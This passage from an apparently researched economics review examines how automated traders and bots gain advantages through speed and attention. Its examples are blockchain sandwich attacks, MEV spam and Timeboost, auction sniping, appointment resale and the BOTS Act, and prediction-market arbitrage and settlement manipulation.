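Users can make their trades harder for bots to see and sandwich by sending them through a private channel to the firms that assemble blocks, instead of through the mempool. Mancino and Rezzoli report that the private share of Ethereum transactions rose from 32% in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025.

Bots had sandwiched some of these users before they switched. Within 60 days of their first sandwich, 37% of victims had started using a private channel, and the figure rose to 54% after the seventh. But private channels were becoming more popular with everyone over those months, so some of the victims would have switched anyway, and Mancino and Rezzoli had no comparison group of users whom no bot had attacked.

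The channels help a great deal, but their protection is incomplete. Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 2,932 sandwiches around private transactions in November and December 2024, which cost the victims $409,000. One bot carried out about 65% of them. Their counts imply that attackers sandwiched roughly 1 in 30 public exchange trades and 1 in 2,800 private ones. This comparison may overstate how well the private channels protect users, because bots use them heavily for their own trades. About 99% of the transactions labelled as an attacker's opening purchase were private.

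In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on supposedly protected trades on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. They found 30,607 on Ethereum, carried out by seven bots that apparently all belonged to one operator. The operator seems to have had only partial information about the trades. The median gap between its opening purchase and the victim's trade was 58 transactions, whereas attackers in the public mempool usually trade right next to the victim.

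Nearly two-thirds of the victim trades on Ethereum had passed through an order-flow auction. These services show a private trade to bot operators, known as searchers, who bid for the right to trade just after it. The searcher's trade usefully corrects the price, and the user gets part of the winning bid, but the user's trade has to be shown to strangers.

One service, MEV-Share, publishes selected details of a trade with a scrambled fingerprint that conceals its identity. Another, MEVBlocker, mixes real trades with decoys and removes details such as the slippage limit. If a user's trade goes to both, a searcher can compute the fingerprint of every MEVBlocker entry and look for a match in MEV-Share. A match proves that the entry is real and can supply a missing detail. A third service, Blink, shows approved searchers the whole transaction and trusts them not to misuse it. Heimbach and colleagues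 cannot prove that the attacker got its information from these services, but it was available there.

Private trades can also become public by accident. Occasionally a validator broadcasts a block too late, and the network drops it. Anyone can then read its trades before they enter a later block. Heimbach and colleagues found another 2,576 sandwich attacks that followed such an accident.

On Base, a faster network linked to Ethereum, one bot apparently did not need to see its victims' trades. Three accounts, probably running a script, bought a different token about every two minutes, spending a similar amount each time. The bot bought the token one or two blocks before they did and sold it afterwards.

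The problem is far larger on Solana, a separate blockchain that has no public mempool. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwiches there, with profits of $345 million after fees. At first, half of the attacks occurred in blocks made by validators with unusually high attack rates. That share dropped to 2% after organisations that direct deposits to validators removed suspected validators in several rounds. However, the daily average number of attacks rose from about 9,000 to 46,000 and later settled at around 20,000. Almost all attacks now stretch across several blocks, and the victims are concentrated among users of a few trading apps. On one of these, Axiom, 98.5% of the victims' transactions carried a flag meant to prevent front-running, but the flag works only within one route to the validator, and most of the attacks apparently used another.

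### Separating block builders from validators

Finding the most profitable order for hundreds of transactions takes expensive software. If every validator had to do it, small validators would earn less and the largest would gradually take over. Ethereum therefore separates building blocks from proposing them. Searchers send profitable trades to specialist builders, which assemble complete blocks and bid to have them used. The proposer, the validator whose turn it is, normally accepts the highest bid and doesn't need to analyze the block.

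Validators adopted this separation quickly. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on MEV, more than 85% of blocks came through the system within two months of the switch from mining. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) puts the share at 92.5% in December 2025. The separation also moved most bidding wars off the ledger, because only the winning block is recorded there.

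But block building became concentrated. Mizrach and Yoshida found that two builders made nearly 80% of blocks between January 2024 and April 2025. The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, was 3,186 for builders, compared with 1,245 for miners in the last month of mining.

Private channels contribute to this. All builders can use the trades in the public mempool, so a builder needs exclusive trades to outbid the others. Users and searchers prefer to send those privately to a builder that wins often, because their trades will go through sooner. A new builder doesn't yet win often, so it struggles to attract the exclusive trades it needs to gain market share.

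The largest builder, Beaverbuild, has since moved into BuilderNet, a shared system that assembles blocks on sealed hardware whose operators cannot read the trades. *Boost+* (2026) puts BuilderNet's share at about 25%. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* describes the market as still concentrated at the end of 2025. But there is little sign that builders use their position to sandwich private trades. Heimbach and colleagues found that the attacks did not cluster in particular builders' blocks.

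### Spam on fast networks

Much Ethereum trading has moved to rollups, networks that process transactions separately and post compressed records of them to Ethereum. Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are among the largest. Each uses a single computer, called the sequencer, that sets the order of transactions and keeps pending ones private.

This has nearly eliminated sandwiches. Gogol and colleagues searched five rollups from January to September 2025 and found that more than 95% of the apparent sandwiches failed basic economic checks. Their formula for the attacker's profit is doubtful, because it predicts a loss even for a bot that buys and sells back in a fee-free pool with nobody trading in between. The trading records are better evidence. Gogol and colleagues looked only within single blocks, but Heimbach and colleagues also looked across blocks and found just 1,889 attacks on Base in three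 years and none on Arbitrum.

However, hiding trades also prevents the bots that correct prices from seeing the purchase that will push a pool's price out of line. By the time the block appears, a competitor has taken the profit. So they send transactions that check prices while they run and trade only if they find a gap. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes one such bot on Base, which made about 350 failed attempts for every success. Including the failures, each success used about 132 million gas for a trade that needs about 200,000.

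That bot is an extreme case. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* covers all the arbitrage contracts identified in the study. On Base, 6.3% of their transactions that interacted with an exchange resulted in a trade, or about 15 failures per success. The rate was 12% on Optimism, 53% on Arbitrum and 96% on Ethereum itself, where fees are high and bots can calculate the profit in advance.

Bots can afford many failed attempts when fees are low. Suppose a price gap is worth 12 cents and each attempt to capture it costs 0.03 cents. Bots can make up to 400 attempts between them before they lose money overall. If the fee rises to 0.3 cents, they can make only 40, but a person who trades once a day barely notices the increase.

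Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and then raised it in steps. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* reports that spam fell from about 26% of gas to below 9% over the following months, while other activity held steady or grew. Earlier, in June 2025, Base had cut its target for gas per block. Spam fell by 34%, but other activity also fell, by 24%.

### How much of the gas is spam?

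Published estimates for the same networks differ by a factor of two or more.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | Transactions that check exchange prices at least four times and move no tokens | February 2025 | 56% on Base |
| *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* | Everything done by contracts known to carry out circular arbitrage | January to March 2025 | 51% on Base, 55% on Optimism, 7% on Arbitrum |
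| Category Labs | Speculative transactions that find out only when they run whether they can profit | All of 2025 | About 25% on Base and on Arbitrum |

The two higher figures for Base are close, even though one includes successful trades, because those trades used little of the gas. Both figures cover early 2025, when speculation in novelty tokens was intense. Spam on Base peaked that April and fell after the June cut, so the average for the whole year should be lower.

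Timing doesn't explain the difference on Arbitrum, where the estimate for the full year is more than three times as high, so the methods must also be counting different transactions. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* includes only contracts that completed at least one profitable loop of trades on the network, so it misses other kinds of speculative bot. Flashbots concedes that its own definition would be easy to evade, because a bot that moved a token on each attempt would no longer count.

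Flashbots, which develops the auctions it recommends as a solution, concludes that MEV has become the main limit on blockchain growth. Its strongest evidence is that Base added 11 million gas per second of capacity between November 2024 and February 2025, and spam took almost all of it. Category Labs agrees that spam takes a growing share of each addition to capacity, but in its model spam's overall share levels off when capacity grows along with the number of users. The recent fall in spam on Base also suggests that the amount of spam depends heavily on a price the network can set.

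### Timeboost: an auction for a head start

Arbitrum processes transactions in order of arrival, which encouraged bots to race each other and send duplicates. In April 2025 it introduced Timeboost, which sells a head start through a sealed second-price auction for each one-minute round. The winner can send transactions through an express lane, while all other transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. Timeboost was meant to turn the money bots spent on speed and spam into revenue for Arbitrum.

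Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed the auctions until April 2026. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74% of almost 495,000 rounds. The average round had 2.4 bids. The winners mainly used the lane to profit from price differences between Arbitrum and conventional crypto exchanges.

Express-lane transactions had a head start, but 30.49% of the 48.5 million failed. Kairos, which sells access by the transaction, had the highest failure rate among the main winners, at 40.8%. In one block it sent six transactions, and the last four failed. Each of the six succeeded when Messias and Ferreira Torres replayed it alone, so Kairos had apparently not checked how the transactions would affect one another.

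Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost fails to reduce spam. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, conclude that it does reduce spam, using data from the two months before and after the launch. They counted identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other, which fell on Arbitrum compared with four other networks. Their estimate from Arbitrum's data alone implies a drop of roughly 40%.

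The two findings are compatible, because bots can send fewer duplicates overall while many express-lane transactions still fail. Capponi and Zhu's comparison better shows what the auction changed, since the failure rate inside the lane can't be compared with one from before the lane existed. Across all of Arbitrum, the failure rate fell from 13.8% to 12.6%, but their data end in June 2025. They also report higher revenue, but their measure combines auction payments with the fees from failed duplicates, so an auction was always likely to raise it.

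The revenue did not last. In February 2026 Kairos opened a service for the kind of trading that Selini and Wintermute do, and both firms began to use it instead of bidding against each other every minute. Kairos then won about 91% of rounds. The second-highest bid sets the price, and Kairos's closest rivals had become its customers. The average price of a round fell from between $10 and $30 to less than $6.

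## Deadlines and queues: bots in online auctions, ticket sales and appointment booking

On auction sites and booking pages, programs compete with ordinary people, whereas most of those competing on speed on stock exchanges and blockchains are professional firms. The outcome often depends on a single moment, such as when an auction closes or new appointments appear.

### Sniping on eBay

An eBay auction closes at a fixed time. Bidders enter the most they are willing to pay, and eBay bids on their behalf, raising the price only enough to beat the next-highest bidder. The winner therefore pays about the second-highest maximum, as in a Vickrey auction. eBay advises people to enter their true maximum early and leave it there, but many bid in the last few seconds instead, a practice called sniping.

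Suppose a camera is worth $100 to Ana and $80 to Ben. Ben bids $30 and plans to raise his bid whenever somebody beats it, as he would in a live auction. If Ana enters $100 on Monday, Ben keeps raising until he reaches $80, and Ana pays about $81. If she enters $100 five seconds before the close, Ben has no time to respond, and she pays about $31. She could win this way even if the camera were worth only $60 to her. The proof that truthful bidding is best in a Vickrey auction doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone submits one sealed bid, and Ben plans to raise his.

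Experts have another reason to wait, because an antiques dealer who bids early shows everyone watching that the piece is genuine. Roth and Ockenfels pointed out in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002) that sniping can benefit bidders even when they all understand the rules, because some late bids fail to arrive. Say two people each value an item at $100, bidding starts at $1, and one last-second bid in ten gets lost. If both bid early, the price reaches $100 and neither gains anything. If both wait, each has a 9% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives, for an average gain of about $9. The seller can expect about $81 instead of $100. Neither bidder wants to go early, because the other would then have time to respond.

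Amazon ran auctions under similar rules in those years, except that any bid in the last ten minutes kept the auction open until ten minutes had passed without another, so Ben would always have had time to answer Ana. Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions on each site from late 1999 and early 2000, half for computers and half for antiques. There was a bid in the last minute in 89 of the eBay auctions and one of the Amazon auctions. Experienced bidders bid later than beginners on eBay and, if anything, earlier on Amazon, so habit and procrastination cannot be the whole explanation. People chose which site to use, so the two groups of bidders may have differed, but Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, found the same difference in a laboratory by changing only the ending rule.

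Most of these snipers bid by hand. Roth and Ockenfels surveyed eBay bidders who had bid in the last minute, and more than 90% of those who replied had never used sniping software. Many kept several windows open and set their computer clocks to eBay's time. Software mainly made sniping more reliable. The typical respondent estimated that one in ten of their planned late bids arrived after the close, and that they failed to place another one in ten because something came up. The website esnipe, which took a user's maximum bid in advance and entered it seconds before the auction ended, reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000.

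The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of sniping. Roth and Ockenfels measured when people bid, not what sellers earned. They expect a fixed deadline to lower the price from any given group of bidders, because some bids get lost. But a fixed deadline may also attract experts who want to hide what they know, so they don't say which rule a seller should prefer. Slower bidders can partly protect themselves by entering their maximum early. In 23 of the 89 eBay auctions with a last-minute bid, an earlier maximum still won. The bidders who lose out are those who, like Ben, would have paid more if they had had time to respond.

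### Bidding cycles in search advertising

In the early 2000s the company Overture auctioned advertising places beside search results. The highest bidder for a keyword got the top place, the next-highest got the second, and each paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its ad. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to a local florist and 80 cents to a delivery chain, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. The florist bids 5, so the chain bids 6 and takes the top place. The florist bids 7, the chain bids 8, and so on, until the chain bids 60. The florist would have to pay 61 cents for a click worth 60 to regain the top place, so it cuts its bid to 5 cents, which is enough for second. The chain now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, so it cuts its bid to 6, and the two start outbidding each other again.

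If each step lasts the same amount of time, the top place costs 33 cents a click on average. A second-price auction for that place alone would bring in 60 cents a click. The florist also holds the top place about half the time, although the chain values it more.

In its search advertising auctions, Overture offered an "autobidder" that took an advertiser's maximum, raised the bid a cent at a time to get the best place it could, and lowered it again when the advertiser was overpaying. Programs made 55 one-cent raises, which few people would have the patience to do. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) examined every bid on 1,000 leading keywords from June 2002 to June 2003. On most keywords, bids followed this pattern of slow climbs and sudden drops most of the time.

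Edelman and Ostrovsky then estimated what Overture would have earned from a version of the Vickrey auction for several places, which charges each advertiser the value that the others lose because it takes part. Revenue would have been about 7% higher for keywords that averaged at least ten bidders, but about a third lower across all keywords. They give more weight to the crowded keywords because bidder numbers were growing. They also used each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value per click, which probably understates that value. Even so, the data suggest that cycling cost Overture money only where competition was strong.

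Yahoo, which bought Overture in 2003, later moved to second-price rules, which Google also used. Under these rules, an advertiser's payment depends on the bid of the next advertiser down. The chain no longer saves anything by cutting its bid after the florist gives up, so the main cause of the cycle is gone.

However, when several places are for sale, bidding your true value is not always the best strategy under this rule. Suppose a click is worth $1 to an advertiser whose rivals bid 80 cents and 20 cents, and the top place gets 100 clicks a day while the second gets 78. A truthful bid of $1 wins the top place at 80 cents a click, for a daily gain of $20. A bid of 50 cents wins the second place at 20 cents a click, for a daily gain of about $62.

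Advertisers still had reason to watch one another, and they seem to have done so. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten keywords about every seven minutes in March and April 2005. The median time before it changed was 14 minutes on both Google and Yahoo. They couldn't see the bids, so they inferred that advertisers were responding to one another, but the value of a click seems unlikely to change that often for any other reason.

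### Free appointments for sale

Visa interviews, driving licences and passport renewals often require an appointment, which offices give out online to whoever books first. In 2014 German consulates noticed that new appointments were taken almost at once, but many of the people who booked them never came. Resellers were charging up to $500 for an appointment in Beirut, Tehran or Shanghai.

A reseller can use a program to watch the booking page and take every appointment under invented names. When a customer pays, the reseller cancels one of the bookings and instantly rebooks it in the customer's name, so it matches the customer's identity documents when the office checks them at the door. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) modelled this trade and tested a replacement booking system in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, an early version of an article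 published in 2021.

In the laboratory version, one reseller and five people competed for four appointments. An appointment was worth between 50 and 100 points to each person, and entering the market cost the reseller 150 points. Since the reseller can book every appointment, nobody gets one without paying, and anyone who values an appointment above the reseller's price should buy. At a price of 60 points, the reseller sells 3.67 appointments on average and makes a profit of 70 points. With only three people, the reseller can at best break even.

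The replacement system collects requests for a fixed period, such as a day, and then assigns appointments by lottery. A cancelled appointment goes into the next draw. The reseller can still flood the lottery with invented names and win nearly every appointment, but it can't transfer those appointments to its customers. It can enter a customer's real name, but that name has the same chance as if the customer had applied directly, so the customer has no reason to pay the reseller.

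The office needs to both draw lots and check names. If it only checked names, resellers would still be faster, and customers would pay them in advance to book under the customers' real names. If it only drew lots, resellers could flood the draw with entries and sell the bookings they won.

Hakimov and colleagues had 240 people in Berlin play 40 rounds each. The table gives the results when five people competed for four appointments and everyone had already used both systems.

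| | First come, first served | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers who entered the market | 79% | 20.5% |
| Reseller's average profit per round | 22.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Average gain of people seeking appointments (adjusted for the shortage) | 37 points | 69 points |

Resellers earned less than the model predicted, partly because people turned down about a quarter of the offers that were worth accepting, perhaps in protest. In a lottery, a reseller's only remaining threat is to flood the draw with entries unless somebody pays. Some players tried this, but it didn't persuade others to buy.

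One argument for resale is that it directs appointments to the people who value them most. It did so in the experiment, but only slightly in rounds where all four appointments were taken. Outside the laboratory, a high price also favours wealthier people, which a free public service is meant to avoid.

Other remedies are less effective. A deposit or cancellation fee raises the reseller's costs, but resale can still pay when demand is high. A waiting list stops the name-swapping, but people join long before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat has reached 20 years, parents put newborns on the list.

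Some Czech embassies draw lots for visa appointments. Nobody can change a date assigned by the embassy in Tbilisi, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Applicants to Berlin's immigration office now submit a form and their documents instead of choosing an open slot, according to IamExpat's *Berlin Ausländerbehörde introduces new appointment booking system*.

### Why one repair does not fit every case

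Amazon's extension removed the advantage of bidding last with little disruption, since only 28 of the 240 Amazon auctions ran past their scheduled end. Second-price rules made constant rebidding less valuable. Edelman and Ostrovsky also considered letting advertisers change their bids only a few times a day, but thought this might slow their response to real market changes or even help them collude. The lottery removes the advantage of being first, much as batch auctions do on an exchange.

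These fixes are hard to transfer from one setting to another. An auction site can deter snipers by keeping the closing time secret, because they can't tell when to place a last-second bid. But a consulate that keeps its appointment release times secret helps resellers, whose programs check the page all day. Collecting eBay bids in batches would make the auction more like a sealed-bid sale, in which nobody sees the price develop.

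Checking names is easy for a consulate, which has to look at passports anyway, but harder for a stadium that admits tens of thousands of people in an hour or two. FIFA drew lots for tickets to the 2018 football World Cup, but resale continued. Hakimov and colleagues suggest checking a small random sample of ticket holders at the gate and turning away anyone whose name doesn't match the ticket, but they haven't tested the idea.

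### The BOTS Act

To control ticket bots, the United States has relied on the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which forbids getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or queue order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought the first cases in January 2021, against three New York brokers that had allegedly used software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The settlement set penalties of more than $31 million, but the brokers owed only $3.7 million because they could not pay the full amount. The next case came in August 2025, after the president ordered the agency to enforce the act rigorously. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, pointed out that this was only the second enforcement of the act in nearly ten years.

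In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the FTC alleges that the company controlled more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and used 49 of them to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per buyer. The accounts averaged between five and six tickets each, so checking each account separately could have found nothing wrong. The company argued that the BOTS Act did not apply because it used no bots. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument in April 2026. The act covers "any person", and people working together can do the same damage as a program. The ruling lets the case proceed, but the FTC still has to prove its allegations. One defendant had already settled with Washington State in 2018 over ticket-buying software, which suggests that the earlier penalty did not deter him if the allegations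 are true.

In July 2026, Elite Events, a Georgia broker that also traded as Smart Scalpers, settled FTC allegations that it employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets for more than 2,400 events through false accounts and disguised internet addresses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026), citing the complaint, reported that its markups were often 100% to 500%. Software helped, but much of the advantage came from cheap labour and extra accounts, which a law worded to ban only bots would have missed. The penalty was $10.7 million, of which the company and its owners have to pay $300,000.

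The two settlements require brokers to pay $4 million in total. Hakimov and colleagues cite an estimate that the American ticket resale business makes $8 billion a year in profit, although much of that business is legal. The sums collected are too small to have changed the economics of resale, and the act's deterrent effect is unknown.

The FTC has also sued Ticketmaster, which runs the queue, and its parent, Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster enabled scalpers and profited from their illegal tactics. A judge ruled in September 2026 that the company must face the suit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation argued in October that the agency was distorting the law to punish Ticketmaster for abuse by others (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). Ticketmaster's incentives matter because it sets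 the purchase limits, decides how strictly to enforce them, and also runs a resale platform where brokers can sell the tickets they bought.

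## Attention: programs that watch every price in prediction markets

Ticket bots and auction snipers win by acting at the right moment. In a prediction market, a program can also win by following more prices than any person could.

A prediction market sells contracts on future events. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" contract does the reverse. If a yes contract costs $0.40, traders as a group put the chance at about 40%. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that the combined monthly volume of two such markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

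Polymarket gives each contract its own order book, so nothing forces the prices of two related contracts to move together unless someone notices the relationship and trades on it. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that platforms list contracts separately and leave the connections buried in the text of the rules. A thousand contracts make 499,500 pairs, and ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Kalshi also lets users create new contracts that combine several events. *On-Demand Combinatorial Event Markets on Kalshi* (2026) warns that the list of contracts can grow very long while traders' attention stays on a few events.

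### The nomination and the election

Suppose a contract on a candidate winning the nomination trades at $0.40, and a contract on the same candidate winning the election trades at $0.45. These prices are inconsistent, because a candidate who needs the nomination to be elected can't be more likely to win the election than the nomination. Each price still looks reasonable on its own, since people who follow the party set the first and people who follow national polls set the second.

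A trader who sees both prices can buy yes on the nomination for $0.40 and no on the election for $0.55.

| Outcome | Yes on nomination pays | No on election pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not nominated | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Nominated, loses the election | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Nominated, wins the election | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The pair costs $0.95 and pays at least $1, so the trader makes at least 5.3% without any opinion about the candidate. This is arbitrage, or profiting from inconsistent prices for the same or linked things. When it spans two markets, researchers call it combinatorial arbitrage. The trader's purchases push the first price up and the second down until the gap closes.

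The profit depends on the candidate needing the nomination to win. A candidate who lost it, ran as an independent and won would make both contracts worthless. Ignoring the chance of a $2 payout, a 5% chance of this outcome would cancel the whole expected gain. The trader must also be able to buy at those prices. If the cheapest offers are $0.42 for yes and $0.59 for no, the pair costs $1.01 and the trader cannot lock in a profit.

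Waiting for the election could tie up the money for a year, which makes 5.3% a modest return. But if the nomination rises to $0.44 and the election falls to $0.43 within a week, the trader can sell the pair for $1.01 and make 6.3%. High weekly returns from this kind of trade therefore depend on other people closing the gap soon after the trader finds it.

### The cost of looking

If only 200 contracts of each kind are on offer at these prices, the gap is worth $10, which is too little to pay an analyst to read both sets of rules. If a language model can read both sets for two cents, and one pair in a hundred has such a gap, each gap costs $2 to find on average.

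According to *Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026), how consistent a market's prices are depends on how much effort it takes to find the inconsistencies, as well as on trading costs. An obvious price gap should therefore close quickly, while one hidden in the wording of two rulebooks can last until searching becomes easy enough. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, had already defined a market as efficient for a given amount of time and memory if no strategy limited to that amount can make a profit. By this definition, the same market can be efficient for a person and inefficient for a program.

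Even a program may be unable to find an arbitrage quickly when a market has many bets of the form "horse A will beat horse B". *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) cites a result by Chen, Fortnow and colleagues that finding an arbitrage among enough such bets is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) first grouped Polymarket's markets by date and topic to make the search manageable. They then used a language model to identify, from the market descriptions, which outcomes within each group depended on one another. For example, one market might be about which party will win a state, and another about the margin of victory.

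Language models are less reliable when they set the prices themselves. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related stock-market events and calculated how much an arbitrageur could make by betting against the answers. Inconsistencies were common and often large. An agent that offered contracts at its own estimates could lose money to a simpler program that only checked those estimates for inconsistencies.

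### What traders have earned

In *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, a summary of their paper, Saguillo and colleagues estimate that arbitrage on Polymarket made about $40 million in profit between April 2024 and April 2025. The total includes profits from price gaps within a single market, which are much easier to spot. If yes costs $0.48 and no costs $0.50, anyone can buy both for $0.98 and collect $1. Of roughly 17,200 yes-or-no questions in the study, 7,051 offered at least one arbitrage.

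Links between markets attracted less attention. Saguillo and colleagues looked for trades that exploited price gaps in 11 linked pairs and found them in only 4. Eleven pairs are too few to establish a rate, but the result fits the idea that gaps persist where they are harder to find.

The easy gaps in basketball markets now close quickly. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, studied games from February and March 2026, when the median gap within a single market lasted 3.6 seconds. They also compared bets on which team would win with bets on the margin. These are linked in the same way as the nomination and the election, because a team can't win by two points or more without winning the game.

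They found 290 chances to profit from that link, mostly in the final minutes of play. The median return was 1.01%, and so few contracts were on offer that traders could earn it only on small sums. The favourite never won by exactly one point, which is the result equivalent to the $2 payout.

These studies measure arbitrage but don't establish how much of it programs carried out. However, few people could find and complete a trade in 3.6 seconds, and ACDC reports growing interest in Polymarket from high-frequency traders who exploit mispricing.

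### Who benefits from consistent prices?

Without traders who look for errors, a wrong price can last a long time. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites research in which randomly placed trades on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, moved prices for weeks, and moved them further where there were fewer traders. The review also cites evidence that people who try to distort a price can make it more accurate, because they attract informed traders who profit from correcting it.

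Arbitrage makes prices consistent, but not necessarily accurate. The two prices in the example might meet at $0.42 when the candidate's real chance of winning either contest is 30%. The profit usually comes from a person whose offer was out of date. Dai and colleagues cite several studies of prediction markets in which a small group of sophisticated traders made most of the gains, which came from ordinary traders' losses.

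The benefit to everyone else depends on how long the error would have lasted. If another bot would have closed the gap a few seconds later, the first bot adds almost nothing to what the public knows, as with sniping on a stock exchange. But a program that connects two markets nobody was comparing may correct a forecast that would have misled people for weeks. The platforms could do some of this work themselves by publishing which markets are linked, so that slower traders wouldn't have to search for the links.

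It is harder to tell whether losses drive those traders away. ACDC reports that Polymarket's daily users more than tripled in a year, to over 150,000, while high-frequency traders took more interest in it. Users did not leave en masse, but newcomers could hide the departure of people who had lost money.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

In the examples so far, traders could not affect the event itself, but they can with Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, launched on 12 February 2026. An "up" contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price, and anyone who holds one can also buy Bitcoin to try to raise the price. A new window opens 288 times a day.

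Suppose Bitcoin started the window at $100,000 and stands at $99,975 shortly before the close. A trader buys 20,000 up contracts at $0.08 each, for $1,600. In the last ten seconds, the trader buys enough Bitcoin to lift the price by $25, then sells it at a $2,000 loss. If the push works, the contracts pay $20,000. The total cost is $3,600, so the scheme makes money on average if it succeeds more than 18% of the time.

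Dai and colleagues looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Polymarket settled the contracts on a price combined from many exchanges, but Binance's price tracked it closely. After the launch, the imbalance between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was still close to even odds, when a small push was most likely to change the outcome. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

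They then selected the 10% of windows with the most lopsided late trading, where the imbalance was at least 16 times the window's usual level. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

| Price of the favoured side ten seconds before the close | Other side wins, normal windows | Other side wins, after a push in its direction |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 to $0.60 | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| $0.60 to $0.70 | 29.1% | 68.3% |
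| $0.70 to $0.80 | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| $0.80 to $0.90 | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| $0.90 to $1.00 | 1.0% | 34.2% |

A burst of buying raises the price whatever the buyer's motive, so the table alone does not prove manipulation. The timing and the reversals are stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues also considered whether firms that had sold contracts were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves. Such a firm would have bought gradually as its exposure grew, and would have had little to protect when one side was almost certain to win.

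It is less certain that traders profited from the pushes than that the pushes happened. Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet (an account on the blockchain) a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the lopsided windows and made at least $2,000 in them. The 821 wallets that qualified made $8.2 million in those windows over eight weeks and roughly broke even in others. But a search for winners among 243,000 wallets will also find some that were just lucky, and those wouldn't be expected to profit in other windows either. The total also leaves out fees and the cost of pushing the Bitcoin price. The records don't show which wallets belonged to programs.

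Ordinary traders can lose without trading with a manipulator. In the paper's model, Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may only be an attempt to push up the price, so they raise their prices less in response. Some genuine late rises then fail to return the price to its starting level. In one calculation, an up contract that costs $0.50 pays out with probability 0.47. On Polymarket, firms that quote prices seem to have protected themselves by leaving. In the last ten seconds of near-even windows, the quantity on offer close to the current price fell by about 64% relative to other windows.

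### Longer windows, average prices and fees

Over a longer window, the price is more likely to move too far for one push to reverse. In the model, after an even number of Bitcoin orders, a push can decide the outcome only if purchases equal sales. If informed traders place three orders in ten, the chance of this is about 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 4% after thirty. Evidence from Polymarket's 15-minute contract supports this. The contract raised the late imbalance on Binance by only about 7%, and the price movements didn't reverse.

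Settling on an average price also reduces the effect of a brief push on the price. If someone raises Bitcoin's price by $12 for the last ten seconds of a minute, the average for that minute rises by only $2. Polymarket announced on 30 July 2026 that it would switch to average prices, a month after Dai and colleagues first published their findings. Since 14 August, the five-minute contract has used 60-second averages.

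In the 79 days before the switch, the late imbalance was 30% above its level before Polymarket launched any of these contracts. In the 79 days from 14 August, it was 13% above that level and no longer concentrated in near-even windows. The 921 wallets that met the definition of a manipulator before the switch had made $7.4 million in the lopsided windows, and they made $8,000 afterwards. Wallets that had won by luck would also have stopped winning, so the change in trading is better evidence that the repair worked. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had switched to pushing the price over the full minute.

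Fees did not have that effect. From the start, Polymarket charged a fee to traders who accepted an existing offer on the five-minute contract. The fee was highest at even odds, at about 1.56%, and the platform raised that maximum to about 1.80% at the end of March 2026. Dai and colleagues did not measure what the fee changed, but the pushes continued until August. The fee is also poorly suited to deterring them because it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the contract's price. A contract bought at $0.08 therefore incurs only about three-tenths of the fee on one bought at $0.50.

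A fee also discourages the trades that make prices consistent. At three cents a contract, the trader in the nomination example would pay six cents in fees to collect five, so the gap would remain.

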